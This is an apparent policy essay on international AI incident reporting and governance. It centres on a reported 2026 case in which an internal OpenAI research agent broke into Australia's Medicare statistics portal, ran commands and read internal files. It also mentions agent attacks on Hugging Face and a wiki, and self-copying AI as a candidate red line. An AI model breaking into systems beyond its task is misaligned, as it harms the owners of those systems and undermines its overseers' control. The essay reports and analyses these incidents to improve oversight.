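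Incident reporting needs both the states where developers are based and the states that might need a warning. A developer's home state can most easily force it to report, but the state that needs the warning could be anywhere, as when Australia needed one in 2026.

### The Medicare incident

The fullest record of the breach is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time (18 June in the United States).

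The agent had found a way to make the server run commands sent through its public interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

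OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

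Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia therefore depended on the company to find and report the incident.

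### What the agreements required

Australia had joined many of the relevant agreements, and none of them required anyone to notify it.

| Agreement | Australia's position | Provision on notification |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles and UNESCO Recommendation | Member of both organisations | No duty; neither text is binding |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Outside the G7, but the code addresses developers directly | Asks developers to share information with governments; voluntary |
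| Bletchley Declaration | Signatory | Encourages openness by developers; no duty |
| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | Signatory to both | No duty |
| Seoul company commitments | For companies, including OpenAI | No duty to warn a government whose systems a model has entered |
| The Network | Founding member | Its founding text lists incident reports among the things partners might share |
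| Council of Europe convention | Helped negotiate it but has not signed | Not in force |
| General Assembly texts and the Global Dialogue | UN member | Recommendations and discussion only |
| Call for Control | Endorsed it on 21 September, after OpenAI's email | Asks governments to share reports of serious incidents; no duty |
| US–China incident channel | Not a party | Announced on 25 September; no public sign of operation |
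| Paris Call | On neither published list of signatories | Published in November; promises early warning without a deadline |

Australia was at Bletchley and Seoul and helped found the Network, so exclusion does not explain why the warning came so late. The agreements lacked the depth to give any country, member or not, a right to a warning. Many governments have been trying to join forums that would not have helped them in this case.

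Domestic laws came a little closer. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report such incidents. California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a 72-hour limit, but they define an incident in essentially the same narrow way. No known case of an agent breaking out has clearly met that definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials decided even the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. The smaller Medicare breach probably would not have qualified either.

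The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note, however, that the act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack. Guidance from the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Reporting the attack to the AI Office would not by itself have informed the Australian government.

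A suitable deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in warning Australia. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have required the warning by 15 August and a 15-day limit by 27 August, instead of 10 September. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because such limits run from discovery.

### How governments could close the reporting gap

The Medicare breach did little damage and involved a model that OpenAI was using internally. An incident with either feature can easily fall outside existing rules. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified data and make agents easier to trace, which could help people notice breaches sooner. Serious cases would require an independent investigation, and developers would have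 to share the lessons.

Australia has started in this direction. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, so reporting is not yet mandatory, despite headlines announcing it. An Australian law could require OpenAI to warn Australia but would not help Kenya or Barbados. A global approach to common reporting standards could help them, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for the review mentions Australia's work on one.

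Two of the Australian recommendations could work against each other. One is to explore legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. The other is to consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. A company that feared prosecution might investigate less thoroughly or let its lawyers delay the report. The law would have to separate what a company discloses in good faith from the evidence that prosecutors may use against it.

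Wong proposed an international version on 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission that Finland and Norway hosted. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then test ways of exchanging it securely. His model is aviation, where airlines and authorities study near misses as well as crashes. He pointed out that near misses with AI may not trigger any existing duty, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The weakness is that participation would be voluntary, so the states that most need to take part, those with the developers, could decline.

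Even a voluntary pilot would remove one excuse for not reporting incidents, the lack of a standard. After Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked a wiki, the company replied that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. This was true, but OpenAI did not need a standard to know that the owner of a computer system would want to hear about a break-in. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, but no international agreement required it to give any single body the whole list.

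Governments may also prefer not to publish. After receiving OpenAI's email, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask the company to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. This can be reasonable while staff are still fixing a weakness. But other countries with similar systems would learn nothing in the meantime, so a reporting scheme needs a confidential channel between governments as well as rules on publication.

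### Many overlapping agreements or one

One argument for having many agreements is that smaller groups can act faster. Finland and Norway published their call in September and held a follow-up meeting with more than 20 governments five weeks later, whereas the General Assembly took almost a year to settle the terms of two advisory bodies. Wong similarly argued for small groups from several regions that develop practical tools before anyone builds an "elaborate new international architecture". Overlapping agreements also provide a fallback when a major power leaves or a host changes the agenda. For example, the Network kept testing after the summits had dropped frontier risk.

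Governments can also try different rules and compare the results. The reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois will allow only a limited comparison, because they will have different deadlines but nearly the same definition of an incident, and the definition matters more than the deadline.

However, a choice of forums makes it easier for a government to join only the undemanding ones. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention frontier risk, and neither endorsed the Call for Control. A single forum would have made it harder for them to appear active on AI while avoiding frontier risk, but it would not necessarily have done better, since they could have weakened its text or stayed out.

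The Medicare case supports the more serious objection that having many agreements can leave no one responsible. Several texts encouraged openness or information-sharing, but none named a person for OpenAI to call. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the obvious contact for the rest of the Network, learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. One agreement with a contact list and a deadline would have been more useful than all of these texts.

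Duplication is easiest to judge in the two scientific reports. The International AI Safety Report and the Scientific Panel have much the same task, and Yoshua Bengio helps to lead both. Their 2026 reports came out five months apart, and the second largely repeated the first on the science of frontier risk. Both found that methods for managing risk lagged behind what the models could do.

The Panel's advantage is its membership and mandate. A government that distrusts a report commissioned by Britain may listen to experts appointed by the General Assembly. Because the Panel's work overlaps with that report, scientific assessment would also continue if the Assembly ended the Panel after its 2027 review. But the Panel has not brought in the United States, and the duplicated work takes up the time of scarce experts. The Panel could reduce the duplication by relying on the older report for general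 findings and focusing on the questions that matter most to its wider membership, such as why safeguards fail in some languages.

Duplication therefore seems tolerable for research, where a second opinion has some value. It is more harmful in reporting, where a company with an urgent warning needs to know which office to contact and what to tell it.

### The call for red lines

A red line is a limit that no developer or government may cross. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter of September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" limits, with robust enforcement. According to an encyclopaedia entry of the same name, more than 200 prominent politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, had signed it at publication.

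Prohibitions are appealing because states with very different laws may still agree on a few things that nobody should do. The United States and China had already done so once, in their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. A prohibition would also prevent developers from setting their own limits, as companies can under the Seoul commitments.

But the letter does not specify the lines, and only suggests possibilities such as banning lethal autonomous weapons or AI systems that copy themselves without human approval. This made the letter easier to sign, but left governments with the hardest part, which is agreeing on the lines. The examples would also need very different agreements. A ban on autonomous weapons would run into the dispute that has already slowed the Geneva talks, while a ban on self-copying would require a test that works on models still in development.

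Such tests are themselves a problem. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of scientists' meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), proposed that developers should have to show convincingly that their models will not cross a line, and suggested rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. This puts the burden on the people who know most about the model. But the Scientific Panel's findings on testing and control suggest that developers could not yet meet this standard for highly autonomous systems. If governments applied it strictly, it could therefore stop some development altogether. Supporters may regard that as the purpose of a red line, but the United States would almost certainly object.

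By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the letter demanded, with only a few weeks left before its deadline. They could still start with one narrow limit that they know how to check compliance with.

### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention would let governments start with fewer firm commitments. In this kind of treaty, states first agree on general aims, regular meetings and a way of adding rules. They then negotiate protocols, which are separate agreements with specific duties, and each state decides which to join. Governments took this approach to protecting the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few firm obligations, but the Montreal Protocol set limits on particular chemicals two years later.

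The design suits AI because the five tasks need different groups of states. A protocol on incident reporting could be open to every state, with a contact point in each. One on testing could apply to states with frontier developers, and one on verification could start with the United States and China. Developing countries would have a say in the convention without having to negotiate every technical detail.

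The most obvious objection is that a convention can take too long to enter into force. The Council of Europe convention was still not in force seven years after work on it began, and frontier models changed a great deal in that time. A state could also join a convention, claim the credit and ignore its protocols, much as the United States joined the climate treaty but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol.

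The ozone comparison may also be too encouraging. Governments could name the harmful chemicals and measure their production, and industry developed substitutes. Governments have no comparably reliable measure of an AI model's dangerous abilities, and a company cannot simply replace a capable model with a harmless one that does the same work.

Governments could build on the Council of Europe convention by adding protocols to it, but any party to the convention could block China's entry. The UN already has the necessary members but would have to negotiate a new treaty. The institution that Finland and Norway want states to explore could later manage the protocols and receive incident reports, but it could not inspect anything in the United States or China without that country's consent.

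A reporting protocol seems the best place to start. It would not restrict any company's research, and the Medicare incident shows that it should have a low threshold, a short deadline, coverage of internal models and a contact who reads each report the same day.

### What rivals could safely share

Verification remains the largest gap, and it depends on two governments that distrust each other. Bucknall and colleagues examine whether such rivals can work together on safety research without giving away an advantage. One precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. Both countries benefited from avoiding accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

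The researchers identify several risks in doing the same with AI:

- Safety research can make models more capable as well as safer. Training a model on human feedback does both.
- A rival that is behind may gain more than the leader from shared results or resources.
- Joint work can expose secrets. Testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon draws on sensitive knowledge about such weapons.
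- A partner could plant a hidden weakness, or backdoor, in software that both countries use.

These risks vary by subject, so a government can cooperate on some subjects and not others. Of the four areas they assess, Bucknall and colleagues find research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols particularly suitable. By the same reasoning, the common incident categories that Wong proposed would be fairly safe. The exchange of testing methods that the US treasury secretary hoped for before the Shenzhen meeting would be riskier if it included tests for weapons.

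American and Chinese scientists already know each other's work. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has kept that position, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. The two governments have cooperated much less.

The finding on verification is encouraging because less exists for verification than for any of the other tasks. But the finding concerns research, and a government can help invent an inspection method without letting anyone use it on its own models. Bucknall and colleagues also assess only the risks of each kind of cooperation, not the benefits, so they leave open how much each would achieve.

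Inspections can reduce the mistrust if the inspected country can examine the methods used. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, and the observed state could check beforehand that the aircraft carried only the agreed sensors. The United States and Russia have since left that treaty, but the same principle could apply to AI if both countries examined the software or hardware used for the checks. American and Soviet scientists developed ways to verify nuclear limits in their Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms-control agreements. A similar experiment for AI could begin with an old, openly available model so that neither country would have to reveal a current one.
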